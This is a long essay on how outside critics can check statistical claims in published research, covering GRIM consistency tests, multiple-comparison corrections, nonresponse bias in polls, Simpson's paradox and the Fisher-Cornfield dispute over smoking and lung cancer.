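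Finally, the critic must know how the authors rounded exact halves. The preprint's example is a trial of relaxation exercises for cancer patients, with 40 people in each group and a self-esteem score made up of eight yes-or-no items. The printed averages included 5.67 and 5.77. Totals of 227 and 231 give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which the usual rule rounds up to 5.68 and 5.78. The preprint therefore classes both printed averages as true but borderline failures, and a commenter on PubPeer, a website for criticism of published papers, called them impossible. But Brown and Heathers allowed exact halves to be rounded up or down in their survey, and by that rule both averages pass. The journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values, so the commenter may well have been right to be suspicious, but these two averages were weak evidence of a problem.

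Even when all five conditions hold, the test weakens as the sample grows. For an average reported to two decimals, the total must lie in a range 0.01 × N wide, where N is the number of answers. With 28 answers, the range is 0.28 wide and usually contains no whole number. With 100, it is 1 wide and always contains one, so every average passes, right or wrong. Below 100, an average that is wrong at random has roughly an N in 100 chance of passing. With 75 answers, a single mistyped average would pass about three times in four, but six would all pass only about 18% of the time.

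The limit depends on the number of decimals reported. It is 10 answers for an average with one decimal and 1,000 for an average with three. A percentage with one decimal is equivalent to a proportion with three, so percentages can be checked in larger studies. If a paper reports that 29.1% of 847 people agreed, the number who agreed would have to be between 246.1 and 246.9. No whole number falls in that range, so the percentage is wrong.

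### The "Smell of Sex" dispute

For *Sexual Chemosignals*, Wisman and Shrira (2020) collected sweat from women's armpits on cotton pads, once after an erotic film and once after a documentary about bridge building. The last of the three experiments used a few more stimuli. Men then smelled the pads and rated them from 1 to 7. They found the scent of aroused women slightly more attractive, by 0.27, 0.26 and 0.18 points in the three experiments.

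Sakaluk, who works in the same field, ran ten checks on the main results and concluded that they were neither reproducible nor credible. One check followed the logic of GRIM. According to the 2026 preprint, it treated each average as if every man had given a single whole-number rating. Under that assumption, four of the six main averages are impossible. Wisman and Shrira replied in 2022 that the attractiveness score was a composite of two or three ratings. They had explained this in the original article's description of the procedure.

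The preprint accepts the reply and assumes two or three answers per man. That still seems too low, because each man smelled a pad from every woman in both conditions, so each average covers all the women as well as all the questions.

| Experiment | Men | Averages (aroused, neutral) | Impossible with one rating per man | Ratings behind each average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 3.60, 3.33 | 3.60 | 24 × 11 women × 2 questions = 528 |
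| 2 | 32 | 2.44, 2.18 | 2.18 | 32 × 6 women × 3 questions = 576 |
| 3 | 35 | 3.02, 2.84 | both | 35 × 7 women × 3 questions = 735 |

Each of these six averages is based on more than 500 ratings, and any two-decimal average of that many ratings passes GRIM. The test therefore provides no evidence for or against them.

Other averages in the article do come from single answers, so they can be tested. The 32 men in the second experiment rated their own arousal once after each set of pads. Their averages of 2.88 and 2.22 fit totals of 92 and 71. The eleven women in the first experiment answered two questions about their arousal after each film, and their averages of 4.64, 1.55, 4.36 and 1.27 fit totals of 51, 17, 48 and 14. All six standard deviations also pass Allard's test. With eleven people, only 11 of the 100 possible two-digit endings after the decimal point can occur, so someone who made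 up averages at random would almost never get all four right. This is slight evidence against anyone having invented the summary figures. These checks wouldn't catch someone who invented the answers and averaged them correctly, and passing them doesn't show that men can smell arousal.

The exchange contained other recalculations, and they didn't all go one way. Sakaluk had objected that the effects were implausibly large. McCarthy, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Broad Agreement, But Notes of Caution With the Implications of Sakaluk’s (2020)*, critique, found that Wisman and Shrira had made them look twice as large as they were. The standardised effect size, d, expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. For two separate groups of people, one can get it from η², the share of variance that the condition explains, by the formula

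d ≈ 2 × √(η² / (1 − η²)).

When the same people give both sets of ratings, the formula should not include the 2. The effect in the first experiment was therefore 0.59, not 1.18. McCarthy and colleagues say they spotted the mistake because they had first made it themselves. They also reproduced the combined analysis of the three experiments, which Sakaluk had reported as irreproducible after entering the figures into an online tool.

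They nevertheless agreed with most of the critique and called the remaining anomalies troubling. Sakaluk praised the correction but stood by the overall verdict. Some of the reasons for that verdict don't involve GRIM. For example, the p-values of the three main comparisons, .010, .044 and .054, are suspiciously close to the conventional threshold. They match the printed test statistics, so statcheck would not flag them. None of this arithmetic tests construct validity, which here means whether rating a cotton pad as "sexy" measures attraction.

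Sakaluk knew the field of sex research, and knowing more about sweat would not have prevented the mistake. The GRIM check required two facts about the instrument: how many questions the score combined and how many pads each man smelled. Anyone who read the procedure carefully could have found both.

### Error, fraud and false findings

*Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for finding anomalies in psychology, attributes inconsistent averages to carelessness in most cases and to dishonesty in rare ones. Brown and Heathers suggest a way to tell the two apart. Suppose two groups of 44 people average 5.36 and 4.77, and the author mistypes the first figure as 5.63. GRIM catches the error because 44 whole numbers cannot average 5.63. The author's software calculated the test statistic from the real data, so the paper still reports t = 2.31, but the printed averages imply t = 3.36.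 A typing error therefore leaves a mismatch between the averages and the test statistic. If impossible averages match the test statistic perfectly, Brown and Heathers think the authors may need to explain why.

In the invented pig study, the figures agree with each other because the imaginary researchers moved the two averages apart by 0.40 each and recalculated everything to get a significant result. This agreement is a good reason to ask for the data. But if the students had answered four questions each, both averages would be possible, and the agreement would be what an honest paper should show. The evidence for fraud, like the evidence for error, therefore depends on how many questions each student answered.

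Brown and Heathers also print what the honest version of the study would have looked like, with an average of 4.27 for the 27 water drinkers. That number fails the GRIM test, because a total of 115 gives 4.26 and a total of 116 gives 4.30. Nobody would suspect them of anything worse than a slip, and they make another in the same preprint, where they divide 297 by 88 and get 3.125 instead of 3.375.

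Inconsistent numbers do not settle whether a finding holds, but sometimes one can check that directly. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models* pooled animal studies of an arthritis drug and ran GRIM on the 11 that reported whole-number scores. Seven showed possible inconsistencies. Leaving out all seven did not materially change the pooled estimates, so the overall result did not depend on them. The remaining studies could still share some other fault that no test of this kind would detect.

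## Many tests, one reported result

Suppose researchers run twenty tests and report only the one that gave p = 0.03. Statcheck will find nothing wrong with the paper, but a p-value of 0.03 is much weaker evidence when it is the lowest of twenty than when it comes from the only test run.

If there is no effect anywhere, a test at the usual threshold, α = 0.05, has a 5% chance of a false positive and a 95% chance of avoiding one. If m tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the others, the chance of avoiding a false positive in all of them is (1 − α)ᵐ. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

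1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

If each of several independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 9.75% for two tests (1 − 0.95²), 34% for eight, and about 64% for twenty. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons.

The oldest popular remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, a result needs a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the twenty separate chances, which is 20 × 0.0025 = 5%. This limit holds whether or not the tests are independent, although Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, write that the correction implicitly assumes independence. When tests are correlated, the correction is often stricter than it needs to be.

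Lowering the significance threshold makes a study more likely to miss real effects. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at 0.05 has only about a 41% chance at 0.0025. In 1995 Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a looser target, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results a researcher declares significant. For m tests, the researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The researcher then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

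Gelman and his co-authors try these methods on a programme for premature and low-birth-weight babies that ran at eight sites. The programme's effect was statistically significant at seven sites without a correction, at five with the Bonferroni correction, and at six when they controlled the false discovery rate.

### What the count leaves open

All this arithmetic passes the relabelling test. Someone who knows that the authors ran twenty independent tests can work out the 64% without knowing what they tested. But "twenty" and "independent" are claims about the study, and a critic often can't check them from the numbers alone.

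Twenty tests of nearly the same thing will mostly succeed or fail together, so the chance of at least one false positive stays close to 5%. Anyone who has the data can calculate how closely the tests are correlated. A critic who has only the paper must know something about the subject, for instance that people who eat more protein also tend to get more potassium. (The average number of false positives is m × α in either case. Correlation makes them arrive in bunches.)

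It is also unclear which tests to count. A study of workplace chemicals and disease will normally also estimate the effects of age and sex, and a critic could add those to the total. In *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, Greenland and Hofman (2019) think this would be absurd, because nobody expects age to behave like another chemical. They say choosing the right set of tests takes "context immersion, not mathematical statistics".

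A reader can't count analyses that the authors never mention, and the choice of what to emphasise can also favour a null result. Greenland (2026), in *Reforming Statistics*, describes a study of antidepressants in pregnancy whose authors first found autism diagnoses to be 1.59 times as frequent among exposed children, with a 95% interval from 1.17 to 2.17. They then switched, for whatever reason, to another way of adjusting for differences between the mothers. The ratio hardly changed, at 1.61, but the interval now ran from 0.997 to 2.59, which just includes 1, or no difference. Greenland calls this "null hacking".

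### Whether to adjust at all

In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of *Epidemiology*, rejected any adjustment of the significance threshold for the number of tests. A lower threshold reduces false alarms where there is no effect but causes more misses where there is one. Rothman thought that routine adjustment rests on a "universal null hypothesis", that chance is the first explanation for whatever we observe, and that this contradicts the premise of empirical research, that nature follows regular laws that observation can reveal.

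Andrew Frane, who defends adjustment, replies that Bonferroni doesn't depend on the universal null hypothesis. It limits the chance of a false positive even when some of the effects are real, and it allows a separate conclusion about each one. He is right, but this doesn't answer Rothman's complaint about missed effects.

*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) raises a different objection in its subtitle, which calls it a fallacy to use a family's error rate for inferences about individual hypotheses. If a researcher predicted one particular effect and tested it, running nineteen other tests doesn't change the 5% chance that this one gives a false positive. The argument works as long as someone picked the hypothesis in advance. If readers hear about an effect only because it had the smallest of twenty p-values, the relevant figure is again 64%.

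Sander Greenland rejects both blanket rules. *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking* (2021) argues that the answer depends on the purpose of the analysis and how much harm each kind of error would do, so people with different stakes are bound to disagree. Greenland and Hofman had already argued that the Bonferroni correction suits only cases where real effects are very rare and a false positive is far worse than a false negative for everyone concerned.

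The heart drug carvedilol shows how much harm dismissing a real effect can do. In the early US trials, 7.8% of patients on placebo died, against 3.2% on the drug, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Effects of Carvedilol on Morbidity and Mortality* (2010). The p-value was below 0.001, which would survive a Bonferroni correction for fifty tests. But the investigators had not named death in advance as the outcome by which to judge the drug, and statisticians on a US Food and Drug Administration committee held that they should have, according to Sensible Medicine's *Can Data Just Speak for Itself*. A later trial that did name it in advance enrolled 2,289 patients and found 35% fewer deaths on carvedilol, as Relias Media's *Beta Blockers for Congestive Heart Failure* reports. The statisticians' caution was still reasonable, since surprise findings about deaths with two other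 drugs, vesnarinone and amlodipine, did not hold up.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima would leave the threshold alone and change the estimates. They doubt that any effect in social science is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting an effect's direction or size wrong. Their method is partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average of all the groups, and pulls hardest on the noisiest estimates. When two groups are compared, the z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) shrinks by the factor

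1 / √(1 + s²/d²),

where s is the standard error of each group's estimate and d is the true spread between groups. If s is 10 and d is 5, the factor is 1/√5, or 0.45. A z-score of 2.5, well past the usual cut-off of 1.96, falls to 1.1.

In 1,000 simulated versions of a study of exam coaching in eight schools, ordinary analysis found at least one significant difference between schools 47% of the time, and partial pooling did so 5% of the time. Of the differences that ordinary analysis called significant, only 63% were in the right direction.

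Partial pooling is attractive because it makes strong corrections only where the groups seem very similar. But somebody still has to decide what to pool. That decision is easy for eight schools that offer similar coaching. Pulling the effect of age towards the average effect of fifteen chemicals would be silly, for the same reason that Greenland and Hofman leave age out of the count.

### One test, chosen by the data

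A few years later, Gelman (*In one of life's horrible ironies*, 2014) admitted that he had written a paper on why we usually don't need to worry about multiple comparisons and now spent a lot of time worrying about them. He was now worried about researchers who had run only one test.

A researcher might look at the data, see a bigger difference among men than among women, and test only the men. If the difference had been bigger among women, the researcher would have tested only the women. The researcher runs one test and reports one p-value, but the chance of a false positive is 9.75%, just as if the researcher had run both tests and reported the better one.

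Gelman and Loken (2013) think this happens all the time without any dishonesty. In *The garden of forking paths*, they imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics problem depending on whether it concerns health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, since men may be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, since women may be more sensitive to context. The researchers must also decide what to do with independents. Each choice can look sensible given the data, and the researchers may never notice that other data would have led them to choose differently.

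Gelman and Loken discuss the psychologist Daryl Bem's experiment on extrasensory perception, in which students seemed able to foresee the position of erotic pictures but not of other pictures. Bem replied that earlier studies had suggested the hypothesis about erotic pictures and that nobody had explored the data. Gelman and Loken accept this account of Bem's motives, but answer that the same hypothesis would have fitted other results, including students doing significantly worse on erotic pictures, because arousal might interfere with precognition.

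This criticism is hard to refute, because it concerns what researchers would have done with data they never had. Gelman and Loken concede that it may seem unfair, but point out that a p-value is also a claim about data nobody observed. Their point seems right but incomplete. Any outsider can ask whether the researchers fixed their analysis beforehand, and a dated plan largely answers that question. Without a plan, the critic has to guess how many other analyses would have seemed reasonable, which is much easier for someone who has worked in the field. Gelman adds in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) that choices about cleaning the data matter too.

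### Breakfast cereal and baby boys

In *You are what your mother eats* (2008), Fiona Mathews and two colleagues reported on the diets of 740 pregnant British women who did not yet know their baby's sex. Of the third who consumed the most calories before conceiving, 56% had boys, compared with 45% of the third who consumed the least. The press focused on another result, that women who ate breakfast cereal had more boys. Mathews encouraged this a little, calling it "the main thing that popped out" for women who wanted a son (Prepared Foods, *Diet determines baby's gender*).

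The statistician Stanley Young, with Heejung Bang and the gynaecologist Kutluk Oktay, counted the comparisons in the study linking cereal to male babies. The questionnaire covered 132 foods, and the women's diets in two periods gave 264 tests. At the 5% level, chance alone should produce about 13 false positives, according to the National Institute of Statistical Sciences' *Paper Refutes Notion that Eating a Certain Cereal will Result in More Male Babies* (2009). With three periods, the count comes to 396.

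Mathews, Johnson and Neil (2009), in *Reply to Comment by Young et al*, said they had used two tests for their main hypothesis. They had combined the nutrients into a single diet score. They first tested whether the score's link with the baby's sex differed between periods, and then tested the period before conception. They looked at single foods last, with no hypothesis about any of them, and left cereal out of the abstract. They blamed the critique on statistics "divorced from the relevant biological knowledge". The journalist Sharon Begley, in *Eat cereal have boys on second thought*, wrote that the number of tests depends on what you mean by "tests" and probably also by "how many".

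Both counts are right, but they apply to different claims. The critics' count is the relevant one for cereal, and the authors nearly concede this in their caution about single foods. The count for overall diet is much smaller, and its exact size matters. At the end of their reply, Mathews and colleagues corrected the p-value for the diet score from 0.00095 to 0.0095 and said that this did not alter the interpretation. The original p-value would have passed a Bonferroni correction for up to 52 tests, but the corrected one passes for five at most.

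| Tests in the family | Number | Threshold | Does 0.0095 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two that the authors name | 2 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Diet score in three periods | 3 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Diet score and energy intake in three periods | 6 | 0.0083 | No |
| Diet score and 132 foods before conception | 133 | 0.0004 | No |

The authors exclude the two later periods on biological grounds. A baby's sex is settled at conception, so what the mother eats afterwards could change the outcome only through miscarriage or stillbirth, which were very rare among these women. If that is correct, the later tests gave the main hypothesis no extra chance of being supported. However, in the abstract the authors interpret the lack of a link during pregnancy as a sign that the foetus does not manipulate its mother's diet. If they had found a link, they could have explained it as such manipulation, which is what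 Gelman and Loken warn about.

The critics used biology too, less successfully. Young told ABC News in *Fueling Modern Pregnancy Myths* that the sperm's chromosomes determine a baby's sex. Mathews and colleagues could agree and reply that diet might affect which sperm or embryos survive. The idea was not far-fetched, since rich diets shift births towards males in mice, cows and horses, according to *Offspring sex and parental health and mortality*. (The size of the effect was more suspicious, because human sex ratios usually differ between groups by less than one percentage point.)

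Better evidence came from the Dutch famine of 1944–45, when rations in Amsterdam fell to about 500 kilocalories a day. *Maternal Preconception Diet and the Sex Ratio* (Cramer and Lumey, 2010) covers 165,231 births in the city from 1938 to 1948. (The paper's five periods add up to 540 fewer, probably because the 38,175 births printed for the prewar period should be 38,715.) Of the 4,860 babies conceived during the famine, 51.8% were boys, compared with 51.4% over the whole decade. A drop to 45%, as in Mathews's lowest third, would have meant about 330 fewer boys. Chance variation could still hide a fall of one percentage point.

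Cramer and Lumey accept that diet and sex may have been associated among the English women, but think it highly improbable that one caused the other. A correction for multiple testing could not have shown that, because it deals only with chance. Their own evidence has a gap, because the women who conceived during the famine may have been the better fed. Many women stopped menstruating, and births fell by almost a third.

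## Selection bias and confounding: seeing the gap and sizing it

If the women who conceived during the Dutch famine were the better fed ones, Cramer and Lumey counted births in an unusual group of mothers, and counting more births would not have helped. This is selection bias, which occurs when what puts cases into the data is related to what the researchers are studying. Confounding is a related problem in which a third factor, the confounder, influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. An outsider can often see that one of these problems is possible, but estimating how much it changes the result is usually much harder.

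### Careless papers and surprising results

Suppose a journal receives 400 manuscripts. Half are careful, half report something surprising, and the two traits are unrelated. The editor rejects every manuscript that is neither careful nor surprising and publishes the rest.

| | Surprising | Not surprising | Share surprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, submitted | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Careless, submitted | 100 | 100 | 50% |
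| Careful, published | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Careless, published | 100 | 0 | 100% |

A subscriber who reads all 300 published papers will find that the careless ones are twice as likely to be surprising, and may well conclude that sloppy work produces surprising results, even though there was no such link among the manuscripts. The computer scientist Judea Pearl shows the same effect with two coins in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013). The coins land independently, but once a witness reports that at least one is a tail, anyone who sees a head on the first knows that the second is a tail.

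The arithmetic is the same whatever the variables are called, as the coins show. But the subscriber can't tell from the published papers whether it applies. The same 300 papers would have appeared if nobody had ever submitted a careless, unsurprising manuscript, and then the link would have been real. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the editor chooses.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how far selection moves an average. The formula in Meng (2018), *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, is

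error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The error is the average among the people in the data minus the average in the whole population. Here f is the share of the population that responded, σ is the standard deviation of answers in the population, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether that person responded. If people with different answers were equally likely to respond, ρ would be 0.

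To derive the formula, we score each person 1 for responding and 0 for not responding. The respondents' average answer is the population average of (score × answer), divided by f. Subtracting the population's average answer leaves the covariance of score and answer, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the score is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle term of the formula.

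Nothing in these steps depends on why people responded, so the identity holds for any sample, random or not, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) also points out. Meng's one condition is that the recorded answers are true. (If researchers invite only a random sample of people, one can treat those they invited as the population and add the ordinary sampling error afterwards.)

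Take a yes/no question that splits the population evenly, which makes σ 0.5, and suppose that 10% respond. The middle term is √(0.9/0.1) = 3. A correlation of 0.02 then gives an error of

0.02 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points, and a correlation of 0.2 gives an error of 30 points. The survey would report 53% or 80% when the truth was 50%.

Few people have an intuition for whether a correlation of 0.02 or 0.2 is more likely, so it helps to convert the correlation into response rates, as Meng does. A correlation of 0.02 means 10.6% of the "yes" people and 9.4% of the "no" people responded. For 0.2, the rates are 16% and 4%. Someone who knows the population can often judge whether one group is likely to respond at four times the rate of the other.

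The number of respondents matters only through f. With a correlation of 0.02 and a 10% response, the survey is about as accurate as a random sample of 280 people, whether a thousand people responded or a million. Meng imagines pooling all the polls from the last weeks before the 2016 US presidential election, which might amount to 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. If 1.05% of other voters responded but only 0.95% of Trump's voters did, the correlation would be about −0.005, and the pooled polls would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The usual margin of error would still be less than a tenth of a point. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data make us more confident in a wrong estimate.

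Calculating ρ requires a true figure from outside the survey, because everyone in the survey data responded. *Big data, big problems* (2021) explains that Bradley and colleagues used vaccination figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in a dispute about surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. After an election, the vote count provides the true figure. Meng's −0.005 is roughly what he found for Trump voters in a large academic survey of 2016. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, did the same calculation for 2024 and got −0.0030 after allowing for turnout. Without that allowance it was −0.0044, which was enough to make the answers of 4,035 Californians only as informative as those of 13 people chosen at random.

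Chooi then used the 2016 correlations as a prior for 2024. Without any 2024 results, this correction cut the typical error in Trump's state-by-state share from 13 points to 5, though the 13 is for unweighted data, which no pollster would publish as a forecast. The correction worked because Trump's voters avoided the survey to a similar degree both times, and Chooi warns that this may not last. It also required a record of how the same kind of people had responded to the same survey before, which a critic who has just come across a poll doesn't have.

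### If nothing is known about the silent

Without such a record, an outsider can still work out how bad the error could be. If 10% of people respond and half of them say yes, the true share of "yes" is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × q,

where q is the unknown share among people who didn't respond. Since q must lie between 0 and 1, the true share lies between 5% and 95%. The gap between these worst-case bounds always equals the share of people who didn't respond, so collecting more answers at the same response rate doesn't narrow it.

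Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply this reasoning, which Manski first published in 1989, to a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532, or about 1.4%. Among those who chose between Trump and Biden, 54.4% chose Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Dominitz and Manski calculate that, with no knowledge of the other 98.6%, the estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

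They then add assumptions. If between 30% and 70% of the people who didn't respond favoured Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If those people were 0 to 10 points more favourable to Biden than the respondents, the estimate for Trump becomes 49.5%, with a margin of 5.1 points. (These margins are worst-case typical errors. The matching figure for the conventional poll is 1.3 points, not 2.5.) Each assumption is a claim about American voters. The range from 30% to 70% rests on another poll, with a response rate of 4%, which found that about two thirds of registered voters identify with a party and divide evenly between the two.

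Pollsters usually try to correct the bias by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily until the sample has the right proportions of groups such as young people and graduates. This works only if, for example, the young graduates who responded think like those who didn't. Dominitz and Manski conclude that weighting is useless to someone who knows nothing about the people who didn't respond.

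"Only a tenth of them answered" is therefore a content-neutral objection, whether it concerns voters or AI researchers. The bounds that go with it are correct but far too wide to refute the survey's result. If half the respondents said yes, the share of the whole sample who would say yes could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, so the survey could still be exactly right. The bounds allow for all the nonrespondents giving the same answer. That hardly ever happens, but you need to know something about those people to say how much narrower the range should be.

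### One table, two drugs

Critics often complain that researchers failed to adjust for some variable, such as age or income. To adjust for a variable is to compare people who are alike in it, for instance men with men and women with women, and then combine the results. Simpson's paradox shows that researchers can also adjust too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* defines it as an association that appears, vanishes or reverses when one divides a population into groups. Pearl's example concerns recoveries among 80 patients, half of whom took a drug.

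| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The drug looks helpful overall but harmful to men and women separately. In this story the separate rows are right. Men recover more often with or without the drug, and they also took it more often, so the bottom row mistakes the men's better prospects for an effect of the drug. Since half the patients are men, the estimated recovery rate if everyone had taken the drug is the average of 60% and 20%, which is 40%. If nobody had taken it, the estimate is the average of 70% and 30%, which is 50%, so the two overall rates are exactly the reverse of those in the bottom row.

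The same numbers could describe patients with low blood pressure after treatment instead of men, and patients with high blood pressure instead of women. Suppose the drug works by lowering blood pressure. Of the 40 people who took it, 30 ended up with low pressure, compared with 10 of the 40 who didn't. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would leave out the benefit the drug was meant to provide. If nothing else influenced who took it, the bottom row is right and the drug helps.

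The advice to adjust for the third variable is thus good for one study and bad for the other, even though their numbers are identical. The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick made this point in 1981 with a similar pair of examples, one about patients and one about the colour and height of plants. Simpson's examples from 1951 differ in a similar way. Pearl credits Hernán, Clayton and Keiding (2011) with noticing that in one, the third variable, gender, is a common cause of the other two, while in the other, about a pack of cards, the third variable is a common effect.

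Pearl shows that adjusting for something that came before the treatment can also introduce bias. Suppose that anxious people are more likely to take the drug and to have seen a specialist beforehand. Suppose also that people with a family history of the disease are more likely to see a specialist and to recover slowly. Among patients who saw a specialist, those who weren't anxious will more often have the family history, for the same reason that the second coin had to be a tail. Adjusting for the earlier visit would therefore create a link between taking the drug and recovering that wasn't there before.

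Pearl does endorse the back-door criterion, a rule applied to a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A single variable meets the criterion if the treatment doesn't influence it and adjusting for it blocks every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Someone who knows no medicine can check this once the diagram is drawn, but drawing it takes medical knowledge, because someone has to decide, for example, whether a drug can change a patient's blood pressure.

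Pearl also describes a sequence in which each further adjustment reverses the result. Students who smoke might get higher grades overall, lower grades than others of the same age, and higher grades than others of the same age and family income. A critic can therefore always name one more variable and suggest that adjusting for it might reverse the result, but cannot know where to stop without some idea of what causes what.

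Dong, Cai and Zhao argue in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that some reversals have nothing to do with confounding. This gives outside critics one more reason not to treat a reversal as proof that a study left out a confounder.

### Fisher's hidden cause

The most famous argument over a possible confounder concerned smoking. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared lung cancer patients in Britain with people in hospital for other reasons, and found that the cancer patients were much more likely to be heavy smokers. Other researchers then followed healthy people to see who fell ill. In one of these studies, the American Cancer Society tracked 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69 for 44 months. *The Case Against the Cigarette* reports that lung cancer killed 12.8 per 100,000 a year among men who had never smoked cigarettes and 127.2 among those who had, about ten times as many. Death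 rates rose with the amount smoked and were lower among men who had quit.

R. A. Fisher, who had invented much of modern statistics and was also a leading geneticist, thought the medical researchers were too quick to conclude that smoking causes cancer. In August 1957 he wrote to the British Medical Journal that any association observed without an experiment leaves two other kinds of explanation open. The supposed effect might be the cause, if the early stages of a cancer, or the inflammation before it, made people want to smoke. Or smoking and cancer might have a common cause, and Fisher proposed the genotype, the set of genes a person is born with.

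In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, a letter to Nature in July 1958, Fisher complained that a unit of the Medical Research Council had interpreted the association between smoking and lung cancer almost as if it demonstrated causation. He also cited evidence that, among male twins in Germany, identical twins were more alike in their smoking habits than fraternal twins, as one would expect if genes influence who smokes. A second letter, *Cancer and Smoking*, followed in August. Fisher thought a common cause might explain why pipes and cigars, with their stronger fumes, were less closely associated with cancer than cigarettes were, and why people who inhaled seemed to get cancer less often.

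Fisher's general point passes the relabelling test because it applies to any two things that go together outside an experiment. That generality also makes it weak, since it applies whether the association is ten to one or 1.1 to one and gives no specific reason to doubt that smoking causes lung cancer. His argument from twins is more specific, and as a geneticist he was well placed to make it. But he needed genes to influence both smoking and lung cancer, and the twin data supported only the first, because they contained nothing about cancer.

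(Fisher smoked heavily himself, which people have held against him ever since. It has no bearing on whether there was a common cause.)

### Nine times as common

In 1959 Jerome Cornfield, Haenszel and four colleagues published *Smoking and lung cancer*, a 40-page reply to this and every other objection they knew of. They argued that the excess risk among smokers was too large to be explained by an indirect association. In the figures they worked with, smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers about 60 times (Zwahlen, 2009, *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*).

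Suppose Fisher is right, and smoking does nothing. Some factor X multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k, and X is present in a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers. Smokers will then appear to have a higher risk than non-smokers, by the ratio

(1 + p₁(k − 1)) / (1 + p₀(k − 1)).

This ratio stays below p₁/p₀ however large k is. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have X, and X makes lung cancer ten times as likely, smokers will seem to have 4.8 times the risk. If X makes lung cancer a hundred times as likely, the ratio rises to 8.3. It can't reach 9 unless people without X never get lung cancer. So X can produce a ninefold difference only if it is at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. It also has to multiply the risk by at least nine, because the ratio can't exceed k either.

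X would have to be nine times as common among smokers, and a share can't be more than 100%, so at most one non-smoker in nine could have X, even if every smoker did. For X to explain the figure for heavy smokers, at most one non-smoker in 60 could have it. Replacing X with a combination of many genes doesn't help, because some combination would still have to be nine times as common among smokers.

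A weaker confounder could explain part of the association. If X is twice as common among smokers, it can account for at most a factor of two. Provided smoking multiplies the risk equally in people with and without X, smoking must still raise the risk at least 4.5-fold, which is a very large effect.

This argument is as neutral as Fisher's objection, and it would work for pallets and bricks. It turns "there might be a common cause" into a definite description of something people can look for, though it doesn't prove that no such cause exists. Cornfield and colleagues added that nobody had been able to suggest a candidate and that the odds of finding one seemed very small. To judge those odds, they needed to know something about smokers. A critic who knew nothing about smokers might have found it quite possible that they differ ninefold from non-smokers in some important way.

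They treated selection similarly. Joseph Berkson, the statistician who first described the effect in the coin example, had suggested that the studies might have recruited unusually healthy non-smokers. Cornfield and colleagues replied that this advantage should wear off over time, and that the two groups' death rates should then converge. But the association was stronger in the later part of the study. Zwahlen thinks they couldn't refute every objection they took up, which included the inconsistent results of animal experiments and the fact that most smokers never get lung cancer. For each kind of evidence, they asked how well it fitted a causal effect and how well it fitted the alternatives.

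Later evidence went against Fisher. *Causation, mediation and explanation* considers the genetic hypothesis effectively refuted by the rapid rise of lung cancer, presumably because a population's genes don't change that fast. That argument depends on accurate records, since opponents in the 1950s attributed the rise to better diagnosis. More directly, twin studies and studies that measured people's genes found genetic differences too small to explain the correlation, according to StatsChat (2013).

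Fisher was right that genes influence smoking. In *CHRNA5 and CHRNA3 polymorphism and lung cancer susceptibility in Palestinian population*, a variant of the gene CHRNA5 made up 29.1% of the copies of the gene among smokers and 15.7% among non-smokers. The study was very small, with only 30 cancer patients, so these percentages are rough. Taken at face value, they mean the variant is 1.9 times as common among smokers. If people inherit their two copies of the gene independently, having the variant in both is 3.4 times as common among smokers, which is still not close to nine.

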